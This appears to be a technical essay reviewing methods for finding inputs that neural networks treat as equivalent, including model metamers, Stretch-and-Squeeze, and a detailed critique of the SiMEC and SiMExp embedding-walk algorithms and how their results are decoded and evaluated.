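Feather and colleagues made the test lenient by asking people to name the image's category instead of asking whether the two images were identical. A person might see that two pictures of a cat differ and still call both of them cats. If a network's invariances matched human ones for this task, people would recognise all its metamers. A single unrecognisable metamer therefore shows a mismatch, but it doesn't show what most equivalent inputs look like. Starting from noise favours noise-like members of the preimage, which also contains the original photograph.

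### What adversarial training changes

Feather and colleagues also made metamers from five adversarially trained vision networks. In every case, people recognised these metamers better than those of comparable standard networks, though not as well as real photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't help. Penalising rough, speckled images during the search made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did.

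One possible reason comes from Salvatore and colleagues, who found that random noise needs a much smaller change to get a confident label from a standard network than from a robust one. If matching a whole layer also takes a smaller change, a search on a standard network can stop while the image still looks like noise.

However, a more robust network doesn't necessarily have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that were about equally robust. The one designed to avoid distortion when it shrinks the image had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex.

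These results don't necessarily conflict with *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), which reports that robust training makes classifiers more vulnerable to invariance-based adversarial examples. Those examples only have to keep the network's prediction, while a metamer has to reproduce every activation in a layer. A robust network could therefore have easily recognisable metamers and still give the original label to a digit that someone has edited into a different one.

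Feather and colleagues found that how well other networks recognised a network's metamers was a good predictor of how well people recognised them. If all the networks ignored the same features, they would recognise each other's metamers even when people couldn't. Many of the invariances therefore seem to be specific to one network rather than required by the task.

### Why a match doesn't give a path

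A metamer can belong to a different equivalence class from the reference. For the function f(x) = x² from the first section, if the reference is 1 and the search starts from −0.3, gradient descent leads to −1, which has the same output but is in a separate class.

The route that the search took doesn't connect them either, because the output changes along it, starting at 0.09 and reaching 1 only at the end. The same is true of an image search, where only the last picture's activations match.

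This freedom is useful for sampling because searches from different noise images can land in separate pieces of the preimage, including pieces that a walk from the reference would never reach. The results also don't depend on each other, whereas neighbouring points on a walk are nearly identical.

But a metamer is a single example that differs from the reference in thousands of ways at once, so we can't tell which differences could occur alone or whether images between the two would also match. To find out, we would need to join the two images by a path like those of Vrabel and colleagues and check the activations along it. An invertible network avoids this problem because we can make a path by varying its unread numbers.

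### Metamers on graphs

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from images and sounds to networks that work on graphs, such as a collection of scientific papers linked by citations. Each paper is a node with a list of features, such as the words it contains. Each layer of a *graph neural network* updates a node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours.

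Xu and colleagues kept the links fixed, replaced all the features with random ones, and optimised these with the loss above until the first layer's activations matched. They did this for six architectures on five datasets. For a graph convolutional network on the citation dataset Cora, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals (1 would mean they were proportional), but 96% of the nodes kept their predicted labels. The features were even less similar when the researchers targeted deeper layers.

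In their theory, as with images, a Jacobian of higher rank leaves fewer null directions. A wider hidden layer can raise the rank, and in their experiments, widening it from 16 to 64 units reduced the measured invariance. Adversarial training and a smoother activation function also reduced it.

The evidence is less direct than for images, because Xu and colleagues use cosine similarity in place of human judgement. Two papers on the same subject can use mostly different words, so a low similarity doesn't prove that the network confuses things it should distinguish.

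On two of the datasets, the inputs were also at best approximate metamers. If the first layer's activations had matched exactly, every node would have kept its label, but only 82 to 92% did.

When Xu and colleagues changed the links instead of the features, only about 80% of the labels matched, even though the new graphs were nearly the same as the originals. They conclude that metamers of this kind don't exist for the two networks they tested. A failed search can't establish that, and a counterexample is easy to construct for the graph convolutional network. Suppose nodes a and b have identical features and the same number of links, and so do nodes u and w. If we replace the links a–u and b–w with a–w and b–u, the graph changes but no first-layer activation does.

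### Scenes that people take for the same

Feather and colleagues asked whether people recognise images that a network treats as equivalent. In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) instead look for scenes that people take to be the same.

In the main experiment, 45 people each looked at photographs until their eyes had rested on one to ten spots. An image generator then had five seconds to produce a new version of the scene from detailed features at those spots and a blurred copy of the whole picture. The viewer saw either this version or the original for a fifth of a second and answered "same" or "different".

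People answered "same" to 29.4% of the generated scenes. The rate was not significantly different (27.7%) when the detailed features came from random spots instead of the viewer's own. In a follow-up with ten viewers, the rate was 54.5% for the full method, 45.8% with only the blurred copy, and 8.4% with only the detailed spots. People therefore seem to rely mostly on the general layout of a scene.

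The rates are hard to interpret. The full method scored 29.4% in one experiment and 54.5% in the other, so the answers must depend heavily on the viewers or on the mix of images they see. Some of the "same" answers may also reflect poor memory after the five-second delay.

These scenes show which changes people overlook, so researchers can compare them with changes that don't affect a network's output. The scenes aren't members of a network's equivalence class, because the method doesn't hold any network's output fixed. *MAME* uses people's perceptual feedback to guide the search itself towards metamers.

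### Pushing an image away while holding one unit

A metamer search stops at the first match it finds, even if a very different one exists. The method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, called Stretch-and-Squeeze, looks for matches that are as different from the reference as possible. It has two goals:

- **Stretch:** make the distance ‖F_k(x) − F_k(x*)‖ from the reference at a chosen layer as large as possible. Layer 0 means the pixels themselves.
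- **Squeeze:** make |a(x) − a(x*)| as small as possible, where a is the response of one unit in a later layer.

The method searches with an evolutionary algorithm and doesn't use gradients. In each round, an image generator turns 50 codes, each a list of 4,096 numbers, into images, which the network then processes. The algorithm ranks first the images that no other image beats on both goals. It breaks ties in favour of responses close to the reference's, then draws new codes based on the top 30%. A full run of 500 rounds takes about two minutes.

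The procedure needs only the responses, so it could also work on living neurons, where nobody can compute a gradient. The evidence so far is a simulation, in which the search found similar kinds of images even when it could measure only 100 of the 200,704 units in a middle layer.

In most experiments, the reference was an image that excited the target unit as strongly as possible. When the search stretched the representation at the pixel level, it mainly changed the image's brightness and contrast. In a middle layer it changed texture and colour, and in a deep layer it changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

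The images stretched at the pixel level were about twice as far from their references as two photographs of the same category usually are. But the response also fell by an average of 34% across 77 units of a robust ResNet50, partly because the references were maximally exciting images, and almost any change to such an image weakens the response. Most of the stretched images still excited the unit about as strongly as the top 0.1% of natural images. They therefore belong to something like a superlevel set with a low threshold, not to an equivalence class.

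For the recognition test, the search again started from random codes, with photographs from 12 categories as references. Twenty-five people classified half of the resulting images, each shown for a twentieth of a second. They recognised images from the robust ResNet50 more often than those from the standard one, but the difference shrank with depth. This may depend on the type of robust training. A test without human participants used images from a network trained to resist changes limited in size at each pixel, rather than in total Euclidean size. Networks trained the same way recognised its deep-layer images at least as well as its pixel-level ones.

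### Two methods with opposite trends

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* also compares its images with metamers of the same photographs. The table gives the average accuracy of six other robust networks, whose answers closely followed people's in the main experiment. Guessing would score about 8%.

| Source network | Layer | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | Pixels | 98.9% | 22.4% |
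| Standard ResNet50 | Middle | 88.3% | 25.6% |
| Standard ResNet50 | Late | 12.1% | 63.6% |
| Robust ResNet50 | Pixels | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| Robust ResNet50 | Middle | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Robust ResNet50 | Late | 99.0% | 88.8% |

For the standard network, metamers become harder to recognise as the chosen layer gets deeper, while Stretch-and-Squeeze images become easier to recognise. Much of this follows from the definitions. A metamer has to match the reference at the chosen layer, so a metamer for the pixels is a copy of the photograph. A Stretch-and-Squeeze image has to differ from the reference at that layer, so stretching at the pixel level changes the picture as much as possible.

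The 12.1% for late metamers should also be treated with caution, because the search seems to have failed to find matches. On average, the metamers' activations were 357 away from those of their references, almost as far apart as the activations of two photographs of the same category (385). For the robust network these distances were 8 and 239, so its metamers did match. Feather and colleagues' result doesn't depend on this comparison, because they checked their own matches.

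### What an image generator hides

A generator trained on natural images makes the results of a search much easier to interpret. The Stretch-and-Squeeze images for the standard ResNet50 lacked the fine, noisy patterns that usually appear when people optimise the pixels directly, because the generator can't easily produce them. But the network does respond to those patterns, and the equivalence class still contains images that have them.

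A search through a generator can miss most of an equivalence class. For a 224 × 224 colour image, holding one unit's response fixed leaves a class of 150,527 dimensions, and a generator with 4,096-number codes can reach at most 4,095 of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* estimates the dimension of the set of invariant images for a unit that detects chickadees, and gets between 10 and 30 with one method and between 230 and 340 with another. These estimates describe only the images that the search found through its generator, so they don't measure how many kinds of change the unit ignores.

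A generator can also make a connected class look disconnected. For the logistic unit from the first section, the inputs with 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 1 form a straight line. A generator that can only produce points of the form (t, t²) would reach this line at just two points, (0.25, 0.0625) and (−1, 1). Someone who searched through the generator would find two isolated equivalent inputs, although the output is constant along the straight line between them.

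Stronger generators produce more realistic pictures but restrict the search further. Stretch-and-Squeeze uses an older, weaker generator because a modern one was expected to add photorealistic detail that units in the early and middle layers don't encode. Raina and colleagues used a modern generator and had to exclude photographs containing people, printed text or clocks, because it draws these badly and a viewer might have answered "different" because of a distorted hand.

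The generator also affects what we can conclude from recognition tests. If people can't recognise an image even though the generator favours natural pictures, the network's invariance must be far from theirs. But when people do recognise an image, the generator may be part of the reason. This matters for the standard network's late-layer images, which have 63.6% accuracy in the table. The metamers in the same table came from a search without a generator, so the comparison changes two things at once. Repeating the metamer search through the same generator would show how much each contributes to the difference.

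## How are the points on a walk turned into images and sentences?

SiMEC moves embeddings freely, and most embeddings correspond to no image or sentence, so we have to *decode* its points before a person can look at them. A search through an image generator, by contrast, always ends with an image, though there are many images the generator can't produce.

The SiMEC text experiments use BERT, which splits a sentence into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 30,000. The common base-size version looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a vector for its position. So at any one position, only about 30,000 points in the 768-dimensional space correspond to tokens, and a walk that moves a vector slightly lands between them.

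Pixels can vary continuously, so more embeddings match an image than match a sentence. But a vision transformer often converts each image patch into more numbers than the patch contains, in which case most embeddings match no patch.

### From an embedding back to an input

Benfenati and colleagues decode a walk in five steps:

1. Choose which patches or tokens may change, and let the walk move only their embeddings.
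2. Limit the embeddings to a feasible region.
3. Build a decoder. For a vision transformer, it reverses the embedding layer. For BERT, it consists of layers from a BERT trained to fill in missing words.
4. Decode the points of the walk.
5. Copy the chosen patches or tokens from each decoded result into the original input.

The last step keeps decoding errors out of the parts that the walk wasn't allowed to change.

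### How tight is the feasible region?

The feasible region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of an embedding. If all input features lie between 0 and 1, the upper limit for coordinate i is

UBᵢ = Σⱼ max(Eᵢⱼ, 0) + maxₛ q(s)ᵢ,

where E is the weight matrix of the embedding layer and q(s) is the vector for position s. The lower limit uses the negative weights and the smallest position value instead.

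Every real input's embedding falls inside this box, but the box also contains many points that no input produces. Suppose a patch has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its embedding is (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). The box runs from 0 to 2 in the first coordinate and from −1 to 1 in the second, so its area is 4. The embeddings of real patches fill only a diamond of area 2 inside it. The corner (2, 1), for example, would need x₁ = 1.5, which is above the maximum pixel value.

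The position term loosens the box further because it takes the largest value over all positions, although each patch has only one position. Using the patch's own position vector would tighten the box with no drawback. Even then, most points inside the box would decode to noise, since most combinations of permitted pixel values look like noise.

For text, the formula hardly limits the walk. We can write a token as a list with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, but the formula allows every entry to be 1 at once. If three tokens have the values 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1 in some coordinate, real embeddings lie between −0.1 and 0.3, while the box extends to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. With 30,000 tokens, half of which have positive values averaging 0.03, it would extend to 450.

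Benfenati and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the box and the real embeddings, but consider the box suitable for interpreting a walk. In their October 2024 preprint, they instead capped the embeddings using the distribution they measured on original inputs. This cap is tighter, but it depends on which inputs they sampled.

### Reversing the embedding layer of a vision transformer

To decode a patch, we subtract its position vector and reverse the linear conversion. Benfenati and colleagues built their vision transformers so that the embedding layer is invertible. For a linear layer, this means at least that different patches get different embeddings. But every embedding comes from a patch only if patches and embeddings have the same number of entries.

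Suppose an embedding layer turns a single pixel x into (x, 2x), so a pixel of 0.5 becomes (0.5, 1). The least-squares decoder returns (e₁ + 2e₂)/5 for an embedding (e₁, e₂). If a walk moves to (0.7, 0.9), the decoder still returns 0.5. The walk has changed the embedding without changing the image, so even if the network's output stays the same, we learn nothing about which images it treats alike.

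This could hide most of the movement in a walk. The digit classifier in the preprint used patches of 2 × 2 pixels, or four numbers each. If each patch's embedding had 48 numbers, only about a twelfth of the squared length of a step in a random direction would show up in the pixels.

When the embedding has fewer dimensions than the patch, as in DINOv2-S, many patches share one embedding, and the decoder has to pick one of them. A reasonable choice is the patch closest to the original. But a walk among embeddings can't reveal pixel changes that leave the embedding the same.

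For images, we can avoid decoding by walking in pixel space, as Level Set Traversal does. If J is the Jacobian with respect to the embeddings, then JE is the Jacobian with respect to the pixels, with E applied to every patch. The null directions of JE are changes to the image. Every point on the walk is then an image, though some pixel values may leave the permitted range.

### Reading an embedding as a word

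Unlike images, text has no continuous values to change before the embedding. To turn points on the walk into sentences, Benfenati and colleagues therefore use a BERT trained for *masked language modelling*, which means predicting hidden tokens from the rest of the sentence. Its final layer scores every token in the vocabulary at each position, and the natural reading is the token with the highest score.

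Such a decoder predicts each word from its context as well as its embedding. A decoded token can therefore change because the walk moved neighbouring embeddings, or stay the same because the rest of the sentence makes it very likely.

A BERT that classifies sentences has no layer for predicting words, so Benfenati and colleagues take one from a second BERT with the same number of layers and the same embedding size. But even networks of the same shape can use quite different vectors for the same word, unless both started from the same pretrained model and have changed little since.

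The preprint used the five highest-scoring tokens at each changed position to build five alternative sentences. At least four of those tokens would differ from the original token even if the walk had not moved, so much of the variety among the sentences could come from the decoder. The model's predictions for some of the sentences from SiMEC walks also differed from its prediction for the original sentence.

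*Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces* (2025) describes a simpler way to read text embeddings, by finding the vocabulary token nearest to each vector. The embeddings came from a search that started with random noise and tried to make an image generator reproduce a given picture. The lookup needs no second BERT and ignores context, but it returns a token even when the nearest one is far away.

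Where an embedding layer can't be reversed, Benfenati and colleagues suggest training a decoder, but it may fail on embeddings unlike those of real inputs. *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026) gives an example from networks that compress an image into a code and rebuild it. Mixtures of two images' codes could decode to a coherent scene, such as a single coastline from a beach and a cliff. But when the training also included random codes, the decoder collapsed onto a single incoherent image. Those codes are more compressed than patch embeddings, but a long walk could also reach embeddings unlike those of real inputs.

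### A cat and an abusive sentence

Benfenati and colleagues show one image example and one text example in the published paper. In both, the walk could change every patch or token, and the step multiplier η was 10.

The image is a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat. After 750 iterations, the decoded images from SiMEC and SiMExp both still look like a cat to a person, but the network labels SiMExp's image "dog". At iteration 780, it labels SiMExp's embedding "horse". Benfenati and colleagues point to subtle changes that people consider irrelevant, such as changes in background pixels.

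The network's confidence on this photograph seems to have been low to begin with. The axes for the class probabilities stop at about 0.4, so a small change could put another class ahead. SiMExp's image is effectively an adversarial example.

SiMEC's image has the same probabilities as the original and looks much like it. The network may be insensitive to some faint change, or the image may have hardly changed. The printed frames don't show which.

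The text example is an abusive comment from the Measuring-Hate-Speech dataset. The classifier can label a comment "neutral", "offensive" or "hate speech", and it labels this one "offensive". At iteration 760, SiMExp's decoded sentence differs from the original in two tokens. A full stop has replaced a noun for a family member, and "die" has replaced the second of the two tokens into which BERT splits an insult. The new sentence is ungrammatical, and the classifier labels it "hate speech". A person might well agree, since "die" can read as a death wish.

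The sentence SiMEC decodes at iteration 760 has exactly the same tokens as the original. The embeddings had moved, but not far enough to change any decoded word, so the example doesn't provide a second sentence that the classifier treats as equivalent to the first.

### Do decoded inputs keep the same prediction?

Decoding can change the network's output, so Benfenati and colleagues also ran the network on decoded inputs at regular intervals. They compared the resulting probabilities with those for the embeddings, using the *Wasserstein distance*. This is the least total cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving some probability costs its amount times the distance it moves. If all classes are one unit apart, going from 90% cat and 10% dog to 85% cat and 15% dog costs 0.05. (The main text doesn't say how far apart the classes are.)

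The median distance was 0.0 for SiMEC and 0.049 for SiMExp. Benfenati and colleagues conclude that SiMEC consistently generates "reliable alternative input data".

That conclusion doesn't follow if the decoded input is the same as the original. The network then gives it exactly the original probabilities, so the distance measures only how far the embedding's output has drifted from the start. A value near zero is evidence that the walk stayed in its class, but no alternative input has been tested.

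For example, suppose a network's output depends only on the first coordinate of a two-number embedding. Token A is at (0, 0) and token B is at (0.2, 1). A walk that starts at A and increases only the second coordinate never changes the output. Until that coordinate reaches 0.52, A is the nearest token, so the decoded input is still A and the gap is zero. Beyond 0.52, the nearest token is B, which has a different output, so the gap appears as soon as the decoded input changes.

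The decoded input changed by an average of 0.0022 per iteration for SiMEC and 0.083 for SiMExp. These averages combine pixels and tokens. If they are brightness changes on a scale from 0 to 1, they equal about half a level out of 255 for SiMEC and 21 levels for SiMExp. If they are shares of tokens that changed, they equal about one token in 450 and one in 12. In the main text experiments, unlike in the printed example, the walk could change only the token with the highest attribution score in each sentence.

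We can't tell from the change per iteration how far the decoded input ends up from the original. For an image, 1,000 changes of 0.0022 in the same direction would cover more than the whole brightness range. In independent random directions, they would add up to only about 0.07, or 18 brightness levels. Measuring each decoded input's distance from the original, and reporting the gap only for inputs that had clearly changed, would be more informative.

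SiMExp changes its inputs more, and an embedding and the input decoded from it sometimes get different labels. On average, 10.9% of these mismatches disappeared, after an average of 290.65 iterations. Benfenati and colleagues call this a "catch-up" effect and suggest that walks longer than 1,000 iterations could make the labels match more often.

A delay is plausible for text, because a decoded token changes only after its embedding has moved far enough. But about nine in ten mismatches persisted, and some of the others may have disappeared because the embedding's label switched back. The top class's probabilities for embeddings and for decoded inputs had an average correlation of 0.32, with an average p-value of 0.08. A correlation of that size explains only about a tenth of the variation, so it is weak support for longer walks.

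### What different displays show and hide

Decoded frames let a person judge whether the input still looks or reads the same. However, some changes are too small to see, and a single frame shows only one point on the walk. An image file also limits pixel values to the range 0 to 1, so two different decoded points can produce the same picture.

A frame's caption should make clear whether its label belongs to the picture or to the embedding. The preprint by Benfenati and colleagues shows a handwritten 8 after 1,000 iterations of each algorithm, with predictions for the embeddings of "8" for SiMEC and "4" for SiMExp. According to the preprint, iterations and decoded outputs don't correspond one to one, because of the capping and decoding in between.

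A *difference image* is the decoded frame minus the original. For the cat, it would show whether the changes were in the background. The differences are usually so small that we have to amplify them, so readers need to know the scale. A change of two brightness levels, amplified fifty times, looks like a change of 100. For text, a list of the changed tokens serves the same purpose. That list would be empty for SiMEC's printed sentence.

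Probability curves show drift at every iteration, which frames can't. But they don't show the input, so a walk that never moves also has a flat curve. The conference slides by Benfenati and colleagues present the experimental results only as probability curves computed from embeddings. Plotting the distance from the original input below the curve would show whether the walk had moved.

The published examples also include a two-dimensional map of each walk, made by singular value decomposition of the embeddings along it. SiMExp's path looks straighter than SiMEC's, which Benfenati and colleagues attribute to SiMExp being designed to leave the equivalence class.

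Another possible explanation is the number of available directions. A classifier with ten classes has at most nine sensitive directions at each point, but usually hundreds or thousands of null ones. Two axes can therefore capture a larger share of SiMExp's movement than of SiMEC's, much of which may be perpendicular to the map.

The coordinates for the cat run only from −0.121 to −0.114 on the first axis. Since they are all far from zero relative to their spread, the decomposition probably didn't subtract the average embedding. The first axis would then mostly point towards that average and might not be the direction in which the walk spread out most. Paths that touch on such a map can still be far apart in the full space.

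### Heatmaps of sensitivity

A heatmap needs no decoding because it colours the original input instead of producing a new one. In the 2024 preprint, Benfenati and colleagues coloured each patch or token by the largest eigenvalue of its pullback metric, which corresponds to its most sensitive direction.

The score ignores all the other directions. If one token has eigenvalues 4 and 0 and another has 1 and 1, the first gets the higher score, although one of its two directions is null. The most sensitive direction also may not lead to a real token. In one example, BERT filled a gap in a sentence with "ham", and "pizza" and "cheese" had the highest scores.

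To evaluate the heatmaps, Benfenati and colleagues used HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 sentences in which annotators marked the words that supported their label. They averaged the marks for each word and measured the cosine similarity between these averages and the heatmap scores. They did the same for two existing methods: *Attention Rollout*, which combines the attention weights (how much each token draws on the others) across layers, and *Relevancy*, a later method by Chefer and colleagues.

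| Method | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.707 | 0.302 |
| Relevancy | 0.700 | 0.315 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.583 | 0.318 |

According to the preprint, this proves that the eigenvalue method is better at finding the most sensitive tokens. It clearly beats Attention Rollout, but it leads Relevancy by only 0.007. If the averages come from the 1,924 test sentences, each has a standard error of about 0.007, so the eigenvalue method and Relevancy are practically tied.

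The annotators' marks also show which words people consider important, but a classifier may rely on others. We could test sensitivity directly by replacing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how much the output changes. The main text of the published version omits the heatmaps and this comparison.

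## How can one tell whether a traversal worked?

For a traversal to work, the output has to stay constant, the input has to move far enough to matter, the points have to be valid inputs, and the sample has to represent the equivalence class. Each condition needs its own measurement, because meeting one doesn't imply meeting another. For example, a flat probability curve is only part of the evidence, because the output also stays constant when the walk never moves or when all its changes disappear in decoding.

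### A measurement for each requirement

For a classifier, a convenient measure of output change is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the current probabilities and the starting ones. It runs from 0 to 1 and includes shifts among the other classes that leave the original class's probability unchanged. For example, if three probabilities go from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), the first stays the same but the total variation distance is 0.06. We should report the largest value over the whole walk, since the output can change and then return to its starting value.

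When a probability is near 1, it barely changes even if the logits change substantially relative to each other. In a two-class network, if the difference between the logits falls from 12 to 8, the probability falls only from 0.999994 to 0.99966. For inputs the network classifies confidently, it helps to report the change in logit differences too.

We need to measure movement by the straight-line distance between the original input and the decoded one, not by the length of the path. We also need a reference distance to compare it with, such as the median distance between two test images of the same class. For text, we can count the tokens that changed.

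A valid image has pixel values between 0 and 1, and an ordinary image file stores each value as one of only 256 levels. Rounding to those levels can erase a short walk. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a walk can end as far as 0.11 from its start with every value moved by less than half a level, and the saved file is then identical to the original. A random walk of 1,000 steps of 0.01 typically ends about 0.3 from its start, which changes each value by only about one and a half levels.

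We therefore have to run the model again on the decoded and rounded input. Level Set Traversal could fail this test too, because its endpoints for the standard ResNet-50 differ from their targets by only about two levels, and rounding could disturb the pattern that keeps the label. For text, the equivalent test is to run the model on a sentence of real tokens.

Representativeness is the hardest requirement to meet, because a walk follows only one of the many curves in a class. A ten-class network has at least 3,063 null directions at a CIFAR-10 image. A walk of 1,000 steps can span at most 1,000 directions, so in a flat class it would never move in at least 2,063 of them.

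Running several walks with different random seeds gives some idea of how much of the class they cover. In a flat class with many dimensions, independent random walks head in nearly perpendicular directions, so their endpoints are about 1.4 times as far from one another as from the start. A much smaller ratio would mean the walks tend to go in the same directions, perhaps because the eigenvector solver keeps returning a similar list.

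If none of 20 independent endpoints shows some property, up to 14% of all endpoints could still have it, at 95% confidence. Successive points on one walk don't count as independent. The 14% also applies only to the endpoints this kind of walk produces, which may differ from the class as a whole. Sampling the class evenly by volume wouldn't be much more useful, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise. We need to decide which inputs the sample should represent, for example the photographs the model will meet in use.

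### SiMEC's probability curves

Benfenati and colleagues tested SiMEC and SiMExp on four models. They trained two vision transformers, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and used two pretrained BERT models. One BERT model fills in masked words in sentences from WinoBias, a dataset for studying gender bias, and the other classifies comments from Measuring Hate Speech. Each walk ran for 1,000 iterations, with the step multiplier η set to 1 or 10. The walks could change every patch of an image but only one token of a sentence.

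The researchers passed the embeddings from each walk through the rest of the network and averaged two probabilities over inputs. These were the probability of the original class, which was most likely at the start of the walk, and the probability of the top class, which is most likely at the current point.

| Dataset | SiMEC, original class | SiMEC, top class | SiMExp, original class | SiMExp, top class |
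|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.705 | 0.825 |
| MNIST | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.439 | 0.833 |
| WinoBias | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.503 | 0.586 |

The conference slides by Benfenati and colleagues repeat these numbers. Neither the slides nor the paper's caption makes clear whether they come from the last iteration or are averages over the walk, or which multiplier they correspond to. If they are averages, the final drop under SiMExp was probably larger than the table suggests.

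SiMEC's two columns agree to three decimal places, so the original class must have remained the most probable almost all the time. The evidence that its probability was constant comes from the curves, which Benfenati and colleagues describe as constant for SiMEC. The columns alone don't show this, because they would agree just as closely if the probability fell from 0.95 to 0.88 with no change of label.

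However, each curve is an average over inputs, so changes in individual inputs can cancel out. If one input goes from 0.85 to 0.95 and another from 0.95 to 0.85, both ends have the same mean, 0.90, and the same standard deviation. Averaging each input's distance from its own starting distribution would avoid this.

For SiMExp, the table gives a minimum for how often the label changed. The gap between the two probabilities is zero when the original class has the highest probability, and it never exceeds 1, so the average gap of 0.394 for hate speech means the label changed in at least 39% of cases. The minimum is 12% for CIFAR-10, 8% for WinoBias and 4% for MNIST.

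### How often did the classes change places?

Benfenati and colleagues also counted how many pairs of classes swapped places in the probability ranking at each step. The table gives the average number of swaps per 1,000 iterations. An asterisk means that the top class changed at least once.

| Dataset | SiMEC, η = 1 | SiMEC, η = 10 | SiMExp, η = 1 | SiMExp, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 11.91* |
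| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.12 | 2.60* | 18.70* |
| WinoBias | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 3.25* |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0 | 0 | 0.75* | 3.64* |

SiMEC averaged 0.12 swaps per walk on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.33, as we'd expect if about one walk in eight had a single swap and the rest had none. SiMExp averaged 18.70 with a standard deviation of 15.90, so its walks varied widely.

The count is a flawed measure of constancy because the top class can fall from 0.98 to 0.60 without a single swap, and two classes with probabilities near 0.001 can swap after a tiny drift. But this sensitivity to small changes makes SiMEC's low counts more convincing. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and the classes that share the last few per cent of probability are often nearly tied. If so few pairs swapped, the whole distribution probably moved very little. I think this is the best published evidence that SiMEC preserves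 more than the label.

The WinoBias counts are harder to interpret. BERT assigns a probability to about 30,000 tokens, and thousands of them are nearly tied close to zero. If the counts covered all these tokens, SiMExp would surely have caused more than 3.25 swaps in 1,000 iterations, so they probably cover only a short list of candidate words.

### Does a larger volume mean more exploration?

Benfenati and colleagues estimated how much of the embedding space a walk explored by first finding the principal components of each patch's embeddings, the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. They kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance, measured the walk's range along each, and multiplied the ranges to get the volume of a box around the walk. SiMExp's box was about ten times as large as SiMEC's, with p-values below 0.001. Benfenati and colleagues conjecture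 that SiMExp's walks expanded faster because they took a "privileged direction".

A tenfold difference in volume can come from small differences in the lengths of the ranges. If both boxes have 20 dimensions, SiMExp's ranges need to be only 12% longer on average, because 1.12 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 10.

If the boxes have different numbers of dimensions, we can't compare their volumes. A box with sides of 0.3 has a volume of 0.027 in three dimensions and 0.0024 in five, so a walk that spreads just as far in more directions gets a smaller volume. This could matter because SiMEC usually has far more directions available than SiMExp.

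Benfenati and colleagues acknowledge that the box overestimates the region a walk explores, since most of the box may be empty. The larger problem for judging SiMEC is that a ratio of volumes doesn't show how far either walk moved. Two walks could both stay within half a brightness level of the original image and still have volumes in a ratio of ten to one.

### A baseline that raises the probability

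The published paper compares both algorithms with a simpler method, which changes the embedding x at each iteration by

±δ∇N(x) + ε,

where ∇N is the gradient of the network's output and ε is a small random vector at right angles to it. The plus sign is for staying in the original class and the minus sign for leaving it. Each comparison used the same number of iterations and the same average δ. Benfenati and colleagues conclude that SiMEC and SiMExp are "significantly more effective" than this baseline.

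The plus-sign version of the baseline moves up the gradient, which raises the class's probability, so a walk that starts at 0.88 heads towards 1. The baseline's plots, which cover both signs, show 40 probabilities, of which 28 are above 0.93 and six are 1.000. Moving up the gradient is a reasonable way to stay in a superlevel set, but it leaves the equivalence class by design, so this version doesn't do the same task as SiMEC.

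The baseline would be much more informative without the gradient term. It would then move only at right angles to the gradient, making it a random walk along the null directions of a single class's probability. Comparing it with SiMEC would show what we gain by also holding the other classes' probabilities fixed.

Using the same δ may not give the same distance either. A gradient step has length δ times the length of the gradient, because the printed formula doesn't rescale the gradient to length 1. For a confident classifier, the gradient is often tiny. If its length is 0.001, a δ of 0.1 moves the embedding by only 0.0001, and the size of the random vector determines how far the walk gets.

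Benfenati and colleagues report that SiMEC kept the original class as the top prediction more consistently than the baseline did. This is evidence in SiMEC's favour, because the baseline climbs the gradient and so should keep its class on top. The baseline could have failed because its steps overshot.

The version with the minus sign is judged by whether the probabilities of the original and top classes move apart, but this is a poor measure of how much the output changed. If the original class falls from 0.88 to 0.36 and another class rises to 0.38, the gap is only 0.02. SiMExp's gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.12, although the original class kept a probability of 0.705. The lowest probability reported for the baseline is 0.347 and the lowest for SiMExp is 0.439, so the baseline may well be able to change the output, though these two values could come from different datasets.

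### A baseline that wanders off

The 2024 preprint by Benfenati and colleagues instead used random perturbation, which repeatedly adds a vector to the image and checks the label. It keeps the vector's direction while the label stays the same, reverses it when the label changes, and adds some random noise each time. In 20% of iterations it starts again with a new random vector.

On 100 MNIST images, SiMEC took an average of 339 seconds for 1,000 iterations. In the same time, the perturbation method produced up to 36,000 images. But many were a single colour or pure noise, so the researchers discarded every image whose pixel values had a variance below 0.01. An average of 19 images remained, compared with all 1,000 from SiMEC.

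A walk can score well on this count by staying near its start. A handwritten digit typically has a variance of about 0.1, so it passes the filter, and 1,000 identical copies would pass too. The perturbation method took 36 times as many steps, and its description includes nothing to keep it near the original digit, so it's unsurprising that it ended somewhere useless.

The filter also lets noise through. An image whose pixels are random numbers between 0 and 1 has a variance of about 0.08, well above the threshold. So the discarded images must have been nearly uniform, and the remaining 19 could include noisy ones. We'd learn more by stopping both methods at the same distance from the original and comparing how much the output changed.

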